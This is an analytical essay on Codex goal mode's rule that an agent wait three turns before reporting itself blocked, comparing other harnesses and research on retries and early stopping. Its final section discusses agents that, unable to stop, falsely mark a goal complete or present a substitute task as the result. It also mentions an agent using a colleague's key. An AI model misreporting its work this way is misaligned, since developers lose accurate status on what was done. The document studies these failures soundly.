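In the May 2026 source code that CSDN reproduces, the agent may not report itself blocked until "the same blocking condition has repeated for at least three consecutive goal turns". The turn the user started counts as the first, and each automatic continuation turn adds one. The agent must also be unable to make meaningful progress without the user's input or an outside change. An agent that has spent three turns on a hard bug therefore may not report itself blocked while it still has something useful to try.

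The turn in which the obstacle first appears counts toward the three, so the agent may report that it is blocked as early as the third turn. The word "repeated" could be misread as requiring three recurrences after the first appearance, which would take four turns.

If the user resumes a blocked goal, the count starts again. Even an agent with a real blocker may not set the status to "blocked" before the third turn, but once it reaches that threshold, it must. It may not keep writing that it is stuck while leaving the goal active, because the harness would then keep starting new turns.

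Codex gives the model the rule in the description of the tool that changes a goal's status, which the model can read from the first turn. It repeats the rule in a hidden message at the start of each continuation turn, adding that the agent must not report itself blocked "the first time a blocker appears".

The rule covers only the formal status. The agent can still write in its first message that the key is missing, and OpenAI recommends asking for progress reports that mention whether Codex is blocked.

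### Turns, attempts and time

A turn can contain hundreds of tool calls or none, so three turns can include more or fewer than three attempts. An agent can spend two hours trying fifteen ways to reach a server and complete only one turn, while another can complete three by reading the same error message once per turn. 60ke interprets the rule as forcing the agent to try several solutions, but the text requires only that the obstacle recur, not that the agent try anything different.

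Three turns may also take less than a minute. In the Codex session that Relux Works described, a continuation turn began about every 17 seconds. At that rate, a package server that needs five minutes to restart would be down for all three turns.

On each new turn, the harness gives the agent the full objective again, with an instruction to inspect the current state before relying on the earlier conversation. An agent that follows this instruction has two more chances to notice a mistake in its diagnosis or find that someone has removed the obstacle.

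### From the April design to the May rule

The first version of goal mode had no "blocked" status. Eric Traut of OpenAI built that version in April 2026 in five pull requests, whose descriptions appear on Navigara (2026), a site that tracks programmers' contributions. One of them, number 18075, restricted the model to marking a goal complete. *Codex /goal Implementation* (patleeman, 2026) lists the version's four statuses as active, paused, budget-limited and complete.

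An agent without the deployment key therefore had no accurate status to set. It could keep trying until the user paused the goal or the budget ran out. It could also end a continuation turn without calling a tool, in which case the harness would not automatically start another turn, but the goal would still be marked active.

OpenAI almost certainly added "blocked" in pull request 23094, "goal: pause continuation loops on usage limits and blockers", which shipped in version 0.132.0 around 20 May. The title's two conditions match the two statuses missing from the April list, usage-limited and blocked. OpenAI's stated reason was that goals kept looping and using up tokens. *Codex CLI v0.132.0 Release Guide* (Vaughan, 2026) gives the example of an agent that repeatedly tries to install a package requiring administrator rights, which its restricted environment doesn't grant.

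OpenAI introduced the "blocked" status so that stuck agents would stop sooner, but the minimum of three turns may well have the purpose usually given for the rule, which is to keep the agent from giving up at the first difficulty. 60ke explains it this way and compares it to debouncing, where a circuit ignores a signal from a switch until the signal has held steady. When a credential is missing, the May rule can stop the agent many turns sooner than the April version, though it takes two more turns than a harness that accepts "blocked" immediately.

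Neither the pull request's title nor the release note explains why the number is three. It could come from internal tests, or somebody may have picked a small number. The wording may have changed since May, because Releasebot listed version 0.169.1 by 18 November.

### Who keeps the count

Vaughan's release guide describes version 0.132.0 as detecting repeated blockers and stopping with a diagnostic message. The published readings of the source code show no program in the harness that recognizes when an agent is stuck, although the guide's description suggests there is one.

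The tool for changing a goal's status accepts only the status, so the model can't use it to name the blocker. According to CSDN and 60ke, the goal record that Codex stores also has no field for a blocker or a count.

The harness can't check whether the same blocker has recurred without the blocker's name. It could still count turns and refuse any blocked report before the third, but neither reading of the code shows a turn counter. The model apparently has to judge whether the obstacle is the same across turns and count them itself. Nothing in the code described in either reading would stop it from reporting itself blocked in the first turn. Willison had noticed in April that goal mode seemed to work mainly through injected prompts, and the three-turn rule also relies on a prompt.

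The log in 60ke's article can mislead readers about this rule. It comes from a Python program of about 350 lines that 60ke wrote to imitate Codex. The program answers "REJECT" to two early blocked reports and accepts the third. It appears to count the agent's reports, so an agent could get one accepted by submitting it three times. Under Codex's actual instructions, the agent should not submit the first two.

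OpenAI could easily enforce part of the rule with a turn counter, which would rule out reports that come too early. To check that the obstacle is the same, the harness would need a description of it, such as the note that LangChain requires with every blocked report in Deep Agents Code. But the model would write those descriptions too, and could give two different obstacles the same name. The record of tool calls would be better evidence, since a program can check whether the same deployment step failed with the same message in three turns. The program couldn't determine from those failures whether the agent had looked for the key in every permitted place.

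The lack of enforcement matters less if the model reliably follows the instruction. Neither CSDN nor 60ke measured how reliably it does, so a user can't assume that a blocked report means the obstacle recurred for three turns. The session's transcript would show whether it did.

### The missing credential over three turns

Suppose a developer sets the goal "make every check on this pull request pass" and goes to lunch. In the first turn, the agent repairs a flaky test and the test suite passes, but the trial deployment stops because DEPLOY_TOKEN is not set. The agent searches the environment, the configuration files and the setup guide but doesn't find the token. It ends the turn by reporting which token is missing and which team issues it.

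The agent is already blocked, because it has identified the obstacle, has no other work left, and knows of no permitted way around it. But the count is at one, so the goal stays active and the harness starts a second turn.

The developer may not know that anything is wrong. According to Navigara, the April version of Codex held back its end-of-turn desktop notification when a goal was still active and the harness expected more work. If the later version does the same, the message that would let the developer solve the problem in a minute will appear in the terminal without an alert.

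In the second turn, the agent inspects the deployment log and the environment again. It might also look for the key under a different name, such as STAGING_TOKEN. If it finds one meant for this deployment, or if the developer has seen the message and added the missing key, the agent can run the deployment and finish. Otherwise the count rises to two. An agent that only reruns the deployment script gets the same error and no new information.

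In the third turn, the agent confirms that the key is still missing, sets the status to "blocked" and repeats its request. The harness then stops, because it continues only active goals.

After lunch the developer adds a key and resumes the goal. If the key belongs to the wrong server, the deployment fails again and the agent needs another three turns before it may report that it is blocked. Restarting the count is sensible when the developer has changed something, because the earlier failures may no longer apply. It is less useful here, because a single line in the log could show that the key is wrong.

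The developer could try to avoid the wait by adding "stop immediately if a credential is missing" to the goal. OpenAI's guide similarly advises stating in the goal what Codex should do when it gets stuck. However, the hidden message tells the model to treat the goal as a task, not as higher-priority instructions. So the three-turn rule would probably still apply to the status, even if the agent stopped working and explained why.

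With a goal such as "make every check pass, or identify the credential that prevents it", the agent could truthfully mark the goal complete in the first turn, as soon as it had named the credential. But the developer could no longer tell from the status whether the checks had passed.

### When two obstacles are the same

Codex's instructions refer to the same "blocking condition", not the same error message, and don't define that term further. Suppose the first error is "DEPLOY_TOKEN is not set". The agent then sets the variable to a placeholder to see how far the script gets, and the server returns "invalid token". The message has changed, but the agent still lacks a valid token, so the sensible reading is that the condition has recurred.

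Identical messages can also have different causes. "Permission denied" might refer to a local file in one turn and to the staging server in the next. An agent that compares only the text could count to three turns without hitting the same obstacle three times.

An agent that changes its diagnosis could keep restarting the count. Suppose a package server is down and the deployment key is missing. If the agent names the server in the first turn, the key in the second and the server again in the third, it never names the same obstacle twice in a row. Both obstacles were present in all three turns, so an agent that tracked them separately could report itself blocked in the third.

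It is also unclear when the count begins if the agent has other work. Suppose it discovers in the first turn that the key is missing, and spends the first two turns repairing the flaky test. If a turn counts whenever the key is missing, the agent can report the blocker in the third turn, and the rule has hardly delayed it. If a turn counts only when the agent can make no progress, it must wait until the fifth. The first reading fits the text better, because the recurring condition and the lack of further progress are separate requirements in the text.

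### What compaction does to the count

The objective survives when Codex compacts a long conversation into a summary, but the count exists only in the conversation.

According to CSDN, when Codex compacts locally, it keeps up to about 20,000 tokens of recent user messages and adds a summary that the model writes. Codex instructs the model to include progress, decisions, constraints, remaining work and important data. A good summary would mention the missing key, but it could easily leave out that the key had been missing for two turns. The agent would then have to guess the count or start again.

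Restarting the count would delay a correct report by at most two turns each time. Compaction is unlikely to interrupt the count repeatedly, because an agent with nothing left to do adds little to the conversation. The risk is greater if each turn involves long searches or large log files.

When Codex compacts a long session in the middle of a turn, it may also remove the continuation prompt and the instructions in it (issue 19910 in Codex's tracker, cited in Vaughan's *Goal Mode*, 2026). The tool description would still contain the three-turn rule, and the next continuation turn would include a new copy of the full prompt. Until then, the agent could lose track of its goal.

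*Codex got stuck in a 9-hour loop*, a user's post on OpenAI's forum, reports a more serious failure. After repeated compactions, Codex returned to issues it had already resolved, and the user's weekly allowance fell from 100% to zero. This is only one report, and the run may not have used goal mode. But an agent that forgets which work it has finished could also forget how many times it has met an obstacle.

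### A turn without tool calls

The April design could keep an agent from reaching the third turn. Under pull request 18076, a continuation turn without tool calls suppressed the next automatic continuation. Suppose the agent finds in the first turn that DEPLOY_TOKEN is missing. In the second turn it doesn't search again and only writes "I still need DEPLOY_TOKEN." The harness then doesn't start a third turn. If the three-turn rule applied as well, the agent could not yet report that it was blocked, so the goal would remain active although nothing was happening.

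According to patleeman, a message from the user, a tool call or an outside change to the goal lifted the suppression. The agent could avoid the problem only by calling a tool in the second turn, even a pointless one. The two rules therefore conflict, because one stops an agent that has nothing to do and the other makes it continue.

It is unclear whether this can happen in the May version. 60ke describes the suppression as still working, while CSDN could confirm it only from a source code comment. The comment refers to turns with no "counted autonomous activity", which suggests that some tool calls might not count either. If the suppression no longer works, the agent gets its third turn and can report the blocker. If it never reports it, it would continue until something else stopped it, such as its budget.

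patleeman also claims that the April loop started only one continuation per trigger, such as the user setting a goal. An agent would then have needed outside help to reach a third turn. Later versions clearly behave differently, as the long series of continuation turns in Relux Works' session shows.

### Budgets, edits and pauses

A goal can run out of budget before the agent has completed three turns. Codex then sends the agent a hidden message telling it not to change the goal's status unless the goal is complete. If the second turn uses up the budget in the credential example, the goal ends as budget-limited, and the developer might raise the budget instead of adding a key. Codex also uses the message to ask the agent to list remaining blockers, so a developer who reads the summary can avoid this mistake.

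Codex sends a different message when the user edits an active goal. That message also forbids a status change unless the new goal is complete, but omits the turn count. If the developer removes the deployment from the goal, the missing key no longer matters. If they only add a requirement, the agent has to decide whether the earlier turns still count.

The text doesn't cover pauses either. The count restarts when the user resumes a goal that was "blocked", but if a developer pauses the goal after two turns and resumes it the next day, the next turn is the third on a literal reading. The agent should still check for the key again before it reports, because somebody may have added it overnight.

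### Copies and alternatives

Bamboo copied the rule into the description of its own goal tool. It kept Codex's name for the tool so that prompts would transfer cleanly, according to a comment in the source file on docs.rs. The description includes the three-turn minimum, with the first turn counting toward it, but omits the requirement to restart the count when a goal is resumed and the ban on lingering once the agent reaches the threshold.

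Bamboo's code is clearer evidence than the readings of Codex that a prompt can state such a minimum without the tool enforcing it. The tool checks that the status is "complete" or "blocked" and then records it. One automated test sends "BLOCKED" in the first call and passes only if the tool accepts it.

Bamboo's evaluator offers some protection against false reports. When the agent claims completion, the tool returns a message that the harness will verify the objective before the run ends, but when the agent reports that it is blocked, the message only confirms that the status was recorded. An introductory comment says the evaluator double-checks the agent's claim, which could cover both reports, but only the completion message explicitly mentions another check.

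CodeWhale, a terminal program for coding models, sets no minimum number of turns in the function that decides whether its goal loop continues. In the source on docs.rs, the function stops the loop as soon as the goal's status is "blocked". It sets no maximum either, and one of its tests confirms that an active goal without a budget continues after a million continuations. CodeWhale's prompts could still include a minimum, as Codex's do.

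| Harness | Minimum before a blocked report | Effect of a report in the first turn | Does the agent have to name the blocker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, May 2026 | Three turns, stated in the prompt and tool description | Apparently accepted, against the instructions | No, the tool has no field for it |
| Bamboo | Three turns, stated in the tool description | The tool records it, against the instructions | No, the tool has no field for it |
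| CodeWhale | None in the loop's code | The loop stops | Not for the loop's decision |
| Deep Agents Code | None in the tool's reference | The tool updates the goal's status | Yes, in a required note |

In the missing credential case, Deep Agents Code would let the agent report the blocker in the first turn, as long as it named DEPLOY_TOKEN. It would also accept a first-turn report from an agent that had searched only one file. Codex's instructions would make that agent continue for two more turns but wouldn't require it to open a second file.

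## When another attempt is worth its cost

Codex's three-turn rule is an attempt floor, a minimum number of attempts or turns that an agent must complete before it may report that it is blocked. A floor helps if the extra attempts succeed often enough to be worth making. We can use a small probability model to calculate how often they must succeed.

### An illustrative model

The numbers in this model are invented, because nobody appears to have published real ones for coding agents. The probability that an agent can get past an obstacle with the means and permissions it has is u. If it can, each attempt succeeds with probability a, regardless of how earlier attempts went. If it can't, every attempt fails.

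Suppose k attempts have failed. Either the obstacle is surmountable and the agent has been unlucky k times, which has probability u(1−a)^k, or the obstacle is insurmountable, which has probability 1−u. The next attempt can succeed only if the obstacle is surmountable, so its chance of success is

a·u(1−a)^k / [u(1−a)^k + 1 − u]

For an obstacle like the flaky test in the pull-request example, let u be 0.7 and a be 0.4. The first attempt has a 28% chance of success. The chance that the next one succeeds is 23% after one failure, 18% after two and 13% after three. It falls because each failure makes it more likely that the obstacle is insurmountable, even though the agent is no worse at the task.

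Now suppose that finishing without help is worth 10 units more to the developer than a blocked report, and that each attempt takes away 1.5 units. An attempt is worth making while its chance of success is above 1.5/10, or 15%, so the agent should try three times and then report. This matches Codex's number only because of the values chosen here. If each attempt took away 1 unit, the agent should try four times, and at 2 units, only twice.

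For the missing deployment credential, let u be 0.02 to allow for a small chance that the key is stored under another name. After one failed search, a second has about a 0.5% chance of success and a third about 0.3%. Together, these two searches lose about 2.9 units on average, almost all of the 3 units they cost. With the flaky test, the second and third attempts together gain about 1.1 units on average. The second gains 0.83 and the third adds only 0.25, partly because the agent doesn't need a third attempt if the second works.

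A uniform minimum requires the two extra attempts in both situations. Among cases where the agent would have reported itself blocked after one failed attempt, more than about 73% must resemble the flaky test for the minimum to be worthwhile on average.

That share has to be measured among the obstacles at which agents give up, because a floor changes nothing for an agent that would have kept trying anyway. If agents are reasonably good at recognizing a missing credential, real blockers will be more common among their first blocked reports than among obstacles in general, and the floor will look worse than if agents gave up at random. Liu's study of stopping rules found cases in which a rule wrongly declared an agent stuck, but it used constructed states, so it doesn't show how often agents in ordinary use meet a real blocker.

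### Tokens, waiting and damage

The 73% figure depends heavily on the assumed costs. The table repeats the calculation with one assumption changed at a time.

| Assumption | Two more attempts at the flaky test | Two more attempts at the credential | Share of first blocks that must resemble the flaky test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing alone is worth 10, an attempt costs 1.5 | Gain 1.1 | Lose 2.9 | 73% |
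| An attempt costs 2 | Gain 0.2 | Lose 3.9 | 95% |
| Finishing alone is worth 20 | Gain 4.8 | Lose 2.8 | 37% |
| After the first failure, a falls from 0.4 to 0.2 | Lose 0.7 | Lose 3.0 | No share is high enough |

Another attempt uses tokens, makes the developer wait and could cause damage. The tokens may matter least if the agent only has to look for a key in a few files. The wait matters if the developer is at the keyboard and could add the key within a minute, but hardly at all if they are at lunch.

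The damage another attempt could do can be reason enough not to make it. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, point out that repeating a tool call that writes data or makes a payment may duplicate the action. A timeout doesn't prove that the operation failed, because the server may have completed it and lost only the reply. If a deployment script times out during a database migration, running it again could therefore do more harm than asking the developer. Woo and colleagues would limit advice to retry to calls that only read data, are safe to repeat, or go to a system that discards duplicates. For other calls, they would have the software check what the earlier call did before trying again.

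The value of finishing without help depends on how a blocked report affects the user. If the report would wake somebody at 3 a.m., that value might well double. If it doubles to 20 units, the agent should make up to five attempts at the flaky test. If the report just waits in a terminal until morning, it interrupts nobody, but work stops for hours. It then makes sense to keep trying the flaky test as long as the attempts use few resources. It doesn't make sense to keep searching for the credential, because the time of day doesn't affect whether the key exists.

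A night of useless attempts can be expensive. In *Codex fail into looping for whole night with a goal*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that Codex asked for a minor authorization and then repeated four or five messages a minute from 3 a.m. to 9 a.m. That would be roughly 1,400 to 1,800 messages, and the user says the loop used up a $200 plan. The agent was running GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort in the Mac app.

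This is a single account without a published transcript, so the cause is unclear. A three-turn minimum can't by itself explain six hours of repetition, since at that rate the agent would have completed three turns in about a minute. Someone in the thread describes goal mode as still experimental, which suggests that the post dates from before OpenAI made the mode generally available on 21 May. That version may have had no "blocked" status for the agent to set. The user says that the original goal and plan contained no such authorization and that the agent should have found a way around it. Asking again was useless while the user was asleep, so the agent should have carried on with the work if the user is right, and waited until morning if not.

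### Whether the next attempt is a new one

The model assumes that a second attempt at a surmountable obstacle is as likely to succeed as the first. After one failure at the flaky test, the probability that the obstacle is surmountable is still 0.58, so a second attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success on a surmountable obstacle is at least 26%, compared with the 40% used in the model. A moderate drop in the success rate of later attempts would therefore remove the case for a minimum number of attempts, even for the obstacle it suits best.

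Yang (2026) argues in *Why Retrying Fails* that such a decline is common because a failed attempt stays in the context window and misleads the agent on the next try. The main evidence comes from the company Verdent, which reported that its coding agent solved 76.1% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, on the first attempt and 81.2% within three consecutive attempts. If every attempt had an independent 76.1% chance of success, three attempts would have solved 98.6%. In Yang's model, the chance of success is 76% on the first attempt and 11% on each later one.

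This model reproduces Verdent's result almost exactly, but the match doesn't test the model, because Yang calculated the 11% from the reported 81.2%. The illustrative model above fits the same two figures without any decline between attempts, if the agent can solve about 81% of the tasks and each attempt at one of those succeeds about 94% of the time.

The two explanations lead to different advice. If Yang is right, the second and third attempts each have an 11% chance of success, and neither reaches the 15% threshold. If the agent cannot solve some tasks at all, the second attempt has a 20% chance and is worth making, while the third has less than 2%. Measuring the share of tasks solved within two attempts would help decide between the explanations, since Yang's model predicts 78.8% and the alternative predicts 80.9%.

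Yang also cites two agents that started each attempt with a fresh context. USEagent solved 33.2% of tasks in one attempt and 49.5% in five. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, five attempts would have solved 86.7%. OpenHands went from 26.8% to 44.1%, compared with a predicted 79.0%. Earlier failures left in the context can't explain these gaps, because there were none. Yang attributes the gaps to differences in task difficulty, which u represents in the illustrative model. So even attempts with a fresh context can quickly stop being worthwhile.

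*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) gives more direct evidence of repetition in six very small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Gumaan chose a tool call that would fail and measured how likely the model was to write it before and after the transcript recorded the failure. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 6% to 54%.

To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't reveal whether the call had worked. Most of the increase remained. Having the call's text in the context accounted for 83% of the effect, so the models were largely copying what they had just written. Telling them not to repeat a failed call didn't reduce repetition. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect.

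Yang recommends clearing the context before a retry, but in Gumaan's tests this produced more exact repetition than any other method. The models always chose their most likely output, so restoring the original context made them repeat the original mistake. An agent that samples its output with some randomness may do something different after a fresh start. A reasonable compromise is to remove the failed call but keep a note of what failed and why.

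Gumaan's rates probably don't apply to the much larger models behind Codex or Claude Code. The effect was weaker in larger models of the same family, and Gumaan warns against extrapolating the trend to models ten times the size. The effect is still a reason to doubt that three turns in one conversation amount to three separate tries.

*The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) uses an exponential curve to describe how successive debugging attempts become less effective, and to choose when the model should start again from the original problem statement. The success rate can fall even if earlier attempts don't harm later ones, as it does in the illustrative model, where attempts at a surmountable obstacle are independent. To test whether earlier attempts do harm, a researcher would have to give the same unsolved tasks to agents that continue and to agents that start afresh.

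Attempts can also resemble each other when they share no context. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) had a search agent answer each of 100 factual questions in ten separate runs. It answered 64 correctly every time and 23 incorrectly every time, so for those 87 questions ten runs were no better than one. Runs that retrieved similar documents also tended to behave similarly, which suggests that a new attempt should bring in new evidence. These were parallel runs on question answering, so they don't measure what a coding agent does after it knows it has failed.

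### What early stopping saves and loses

Some researchers have tried the opposite of a minimum number of attempts, stopping a run as soon as it looks likely to fail. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on a model's activations, the internal values it computes while producing text. After each of the first six rounds, a classifier estimates how likely the run is to fail, and the system ends the run if the estimate is above a threshold. The researchers set the thresholds so that a chosen share of the runs that would have succeeded pass all six checks.

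The experiments tested three models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on a crafting game and a simulated shop. The savings varied by model and task.

| Successful runs the system may cut off | Generated tokens saved |
|---|---|
| 10% | 25–60% |
| 5% | 14–45% |
| 3% | 7–32% |

These losses are shares of the runs that would have succeeded. If 40 out of 100 runs would have succeeded, the most permissive setting loses about four of those 40. That is a good trade for a company running millions of cheap searches, but a bad one for a developer who loses a run that would have saved an afternoon.

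In these results, failure was sometimes predictable almost immediately. In the crafting game, after the first round, the classifier for the 7-billion-parameter model rated a failing run as more likely to fail than a successful one 86% of the time. Signs visible from outside, such as error messages and output length, were much less useful. At the 5% setting, using them saved 9.9% of tokens for one model in the shop, compared with 41.6% using activations. Ordinary users of Codex or Claude Code have no access to activations, so only companies that run the models themselves could use this method.

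The method was also less effective on harder tasks. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, it saved 10.7% of tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model and only 1–4% for the smallest one. Stopping early also doesn't reveal why the agent was likely to fail. The agent may have misunderstood the task, in which case the user has no missing credential to supply. Ruan and colleagues suggest spending the saved computation on new attempts, but they didn't test whether agents would then finish more tasks.

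In *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful*, Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025) tried two methods that need no access to activations. In the first, they told the agent it could exit when further progress seemed unlikely. In the second, the same model reviewed the history after each step and decided whether to stop. Both methods also let the agent stop when it believed it had finished.

With the step-by-step review, Llama 3.1 70B used 29% fewer steps in ALFWorld, and its success rate fell from 76.1% to 70.2%. In two other simulated environments, it used about half as many steps and its success rate fell by around seven percentage points. Lu and colleagues call the losses minor, which fits their measure of partial progress better than it fits these success rates.

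Some combinations did much worse. In the BabyAI grid world, Llama 3.1 8B stopped after an average of 6.6 steps instead of 27.1, and its success rate fell from 41.1% to 16.1%. Mistral 24B's success rate in ALFWorld fell from 58.2% to 31.3% when it was allowed to exit, but only to 57.5% with the step-by-step review. A stopping rule that works for one model can therefore cause many false blocked reports from another. A minimum number of attempts may also work for one model but not another.

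An early exit is more valuable if someone more capable takes over. Lu and colleagues let Mistral 24B exit from difficult ALFWorld tasks and gave the remaining steps to Llama 3.1 70B. They report that this raised the success rate by more than 10% within the same 40-step limit. Their discussion of individual cases suggests a smaller gain, with seven tasks won and two lost out of 134. Still, when help is available, reporting a block early can be better even if the agent might eventually have succeeded.

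*BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long simulated cases that they handle on behalf of patients. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 744 ended because the agent declared itself finished while required work was still open, and 219 because it reached the action limit. Raising the limit would do little for the agents that stopped early. Requiring a minimum number of attempts before a blocked report wouldn't help them either, because they ended their runs by calling a "finish" tool. They needed a better check of whether the required work was done.

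*OWE-Bench* (2026) varied the time limit on long engineering tasks from 1/128 of the full limit upwards. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol worked almost until the deadline at every limit, while two Claude models stopped on their own after a fairly constant share of the allowed time. Stopping early usually lost more than it saved, and a full-length run was 5.7 percentage points better than stopping early and choosing among results. But on an aircraft design task, some agents worked past their best design and submitted a worse one. The Claude models seem to have planned around the stated limit, so an agent might also plan around a stated minimum and spread one attempt over three turns.

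### Experiments on the floor itself

No published experiment appears to have given agents the same tasks with different minimum numbers of attempts before they could report being blocked. The closest is a test in *PaperBench* (2025), where agents try to replicate AI research papers. The researchers noticed that models often stopped long before their time ran out, so they built a version of the agent that could not end the task early. Scores rose significantly for OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini. Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperformed o1 with the ordinary version but did worse than o1 with the new one.

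The new version also included prompts encouraging the agent to work in small steps, so we can't credit the gain to the ban on stopping alone. The researchers suspect that these prompts suited OpenAI's models better. The tasks also had enough useful work to fill the available time. The result supports pushing an agent to keep trying when it gives up on the flaky test, but it has little bearing on an agent that lacks a credential.

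Someone could adapt the design of *AgentTime* (2026). It removes the usual time limits from 222 tasks in existing benchmarks, asks agents to work for a specified number of minutes, and scores both the results and the time taken. Each task has three requested durations, chosen so that the agent may have too little time or too much. But each duration covers the whole task, so an agent can fill thirty minutes without making a second attempt at the obstacle that stopped it.

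A proper test would mix tasks with a surmountable obstacle and otherwise similar tasks with a real blocker. It would run both kinds with a minimum of one, two, three and five turns before the agent may report being blocked, and count the false blocked reports avoided, the turns wasted on real blockers and any damage the agent does. It would also show whether agents use the extra turns to try anything new.

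### Alternatives to a fixed floor

A harness could instead base the minimum number of attempts on the kind of blocker, require the attempts to differ, or set an attempt cap, a maximum after which it stops the run itself. The table applies each rule to three obstacles.

| Rule | Flaky test | Missing credential | Overloaded server | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three turns for every obstacle | Likely to help | Wastes two turns | Three turns may pass before the server recovers | Ignores what the agent knows about the obstacle |
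| Minimum by kind of blocker | Several attempts | A report after one thorough search | Retries spread over a set time | A wrong classification leads to the wrong rule |
| Attempts that differ | Tests several explanations | Searches several permitted places, then reports | Forbids the retry that would work | Someone has to judge whether attempts really differ |
| Attempt cap | Ends a long search, perhaps too soon | Ends an endless loop | Ends the retries | Does nothing about giving up early |

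The best evidence for setting the minimum number of attempts by kind of error comes from Woo and colleagues, who divide tool errors into four kinds. After a transient error, such as a dropped connection, the agent should repeat the same request. After a fixable error, it should change the thing named in the error message. After an unrecoverable error, such as a refusal of access, it should report to the user. An ambiguous error, such as a missing file, has no single correct response. Their software recognizes the kind from the error text and adds a sentence of guidance to the conversation, except when the error is ambiguous.

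They tried this in a coding agent with two Qwen models on tasks that required data from a service. When the service refused access, the agent with guidance made one request and reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without guidance, the two models averaged 7.7 and 3.8 requests and reported the problem in 67% and 50% of runs. They also wrote a result file in 33% and 50% of runs, despite having no data. These percentages are rough because each model had only six tasks, but they don't support the idea that an agent should try a forbidden request three times.

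After transient errors, by contrast, models retried too rarely. In a separate test, five of six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters, given no guidance, repeated a call after a transient error in at most 37% of cases. A minimum would make sense here, but it should be a waiting time rather than a number of retries.

Classification errors reduce the benefit of guidance. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberately broken tools, Woo and colleagues' rules produced no guidance for about two-thirds of explicit errors. The guidance was correct for 29.8% of them and wrong for 3.9%. Success on these errors still rose by 14.2 percentage points for the smaller models and 10.5 for the larger ones. A comparison system given the exact type of every error scored another 17 to 19 points higher.

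In the illustrative model, the classifier doesn't have to be very accurate. Suppose half of first blocks resemble the flaky test and half the missing credential. A uniform floor then loses about 0.9 units per block, while a floor applied only to the flaky tests gains about 0.5. The selective floor is still better than no floor if the classifier mislabels fewer than about 27% of blocks of either kind. When Woo and colleagues' rules gave guidance on ToolMaze, it was wrong about 12% of the time.

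An agent that decides for itself what kind of blocker it has met can stop at once if it wrongly believes a credential is missing. A fixed minimum number of attempts reduces this risk. Codex's rule, for example, gives the agent two more turns to discover the mistake. A harness could also reduce the risk by checking the blocked report against the record of tool calls.

Requiring different attempts would address the repetition that Gumaan found, but an instruction in the prompt may not be enough. The harness could require the agent to name a new explanation for the failure before each attempt, then check that the next tool calls test it. This suits a hard bug, but if a server is overloaded, the agent should retry the same request later. The rule also needs an exception for an agent that has run out of permitted approaches. Otherwise, the agent could use a colleague's key just to try something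 new.

Attempt caps are already common. *PAST-Bench* (2026) lists how several agent programs retry a failed request to the language model. One makes up to three attempts with growing delays, another retries three times after 1, 2 and 4 seconds, and a third retries twice. Codex instead treats three as a minimum. The capped retries handle brief failures of a model server, where waiting a few seconds can help but a fourth attempt probably won't.

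The harness in *WorldBench* (2026) marks an agent as stuck after five identical actions in a row and limits each task to 30 steps. A repetition rule like this could have ended the overnight Codex loop within a couple of minutes, if the repeated messages were identical and the harness counted messages as actions. An agent that rewords its request slightly each time would not trigger the rule, so the harness still needs a limit on total steps or tokens.

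## What an agent does when it is not allowed to stop

An attempt floor is meant to make an agent work longer on an obstacle, but it may also change what the agent reports. Suppose an agent can't find the deployment key and isn't allowed to report itself blocked for another two turns. It can look again, but it can also mark the goal complete, or do some easier work and present that as the result.

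### How a floor could lead to false reports

The argument that requiring a minimum number of attempts makes reports less honest depends on three claims: the agent is under pressure to end its run, it cannot yet report "blocked", and the check on "complete" is imperfect. If all three are true, some runs that are really stuck will end with the agent falsely claiming success or doing a substitute task.

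Models differ a lot in how readily they end a run. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave eight models software repair tasks in a damaged environment, for example one with a read-only source folder. Agents had 80 steps and could submit their work at any point, marked as unverified. When only outside help could remove the fault, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra always ended the run themselves, while Claude Haiku 4.5 used up its steps in 90% of runs and Kimi K2.5 in 87%. A minimum number of attempts would be unlikely to make Haiku or Kimi end a run with a false claim, because they rarely ended runs themselves.

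Across the eight models, about 51% of these runs ended with an honest "unverified" label and 34% ran out of steps. In the remaining 15%, the agent ended the run without that label, so any false claims to have verified the repair must be in this group. Stuck agents therefore wasted work more often than they falsely claimed success, at least when they could end the run honestly.

A substitute task can be honest. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash could not edit the locked source folder and worked on a throwaway copy instead. An agent without a deployment key could try the deployment script against a mock server. That may help the developer if the agent says what it did, but it becomes a false success if the agent then marks "make every check pass" as complete.

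Whether an agent can report "blocked" early depends on the harness. A harness that enforced the minimum in code would prevent it, but in Codex only the instructions forbid it, and the tool apparently accepts an early report. The same tool description, which CSDN reproduces, allows "complete" only when "no required work remains". For Codex, the argument therefore needs an agent that obeys the rule about "blocked" but breaks the rule about "complete". This is plausible because counting to three leaves little room for interpretation, while an agent can conclude that the deployment check was optional.

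The claim that completion checks are weak is the best supported of the three, because Codex's audit relies on the model that did the work. Still, an agent in Codex has to wait only two more turns before it can accurately report that it is blocked, and those turns can be short, so it has less reason to falsely claim that it is finished than an agent that can never report a block.

### Saying it in prose

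The main reply to the argument is that the floor delays only the formal status, so the agent can still write in its first turn that DEPLOY_TOKEN is missing. An agent that makes a false claim under the floor could therefore have told the truth instead.

The reply is weaker if nobody is reading. If the developer is at lunch when the agent marks the goal complete in the second turn, they will see that status when they return and may never scroll up to the earlier message.

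A formal report can also trigger help when no person is watching. In a separate experiment, Chen, Zhao and colleagues added a program to the harness that checked for signs of a lasting fault and reminded the model to review the remaining work. The share of runs in which Qwen3-Coder-30B formally asked for help rose from 16.3% to 42.5%. After each accepted request, a script removed the fault, as an administrator might. Asking for help only in prose would not have started the script. The share of tasks the agent finished rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

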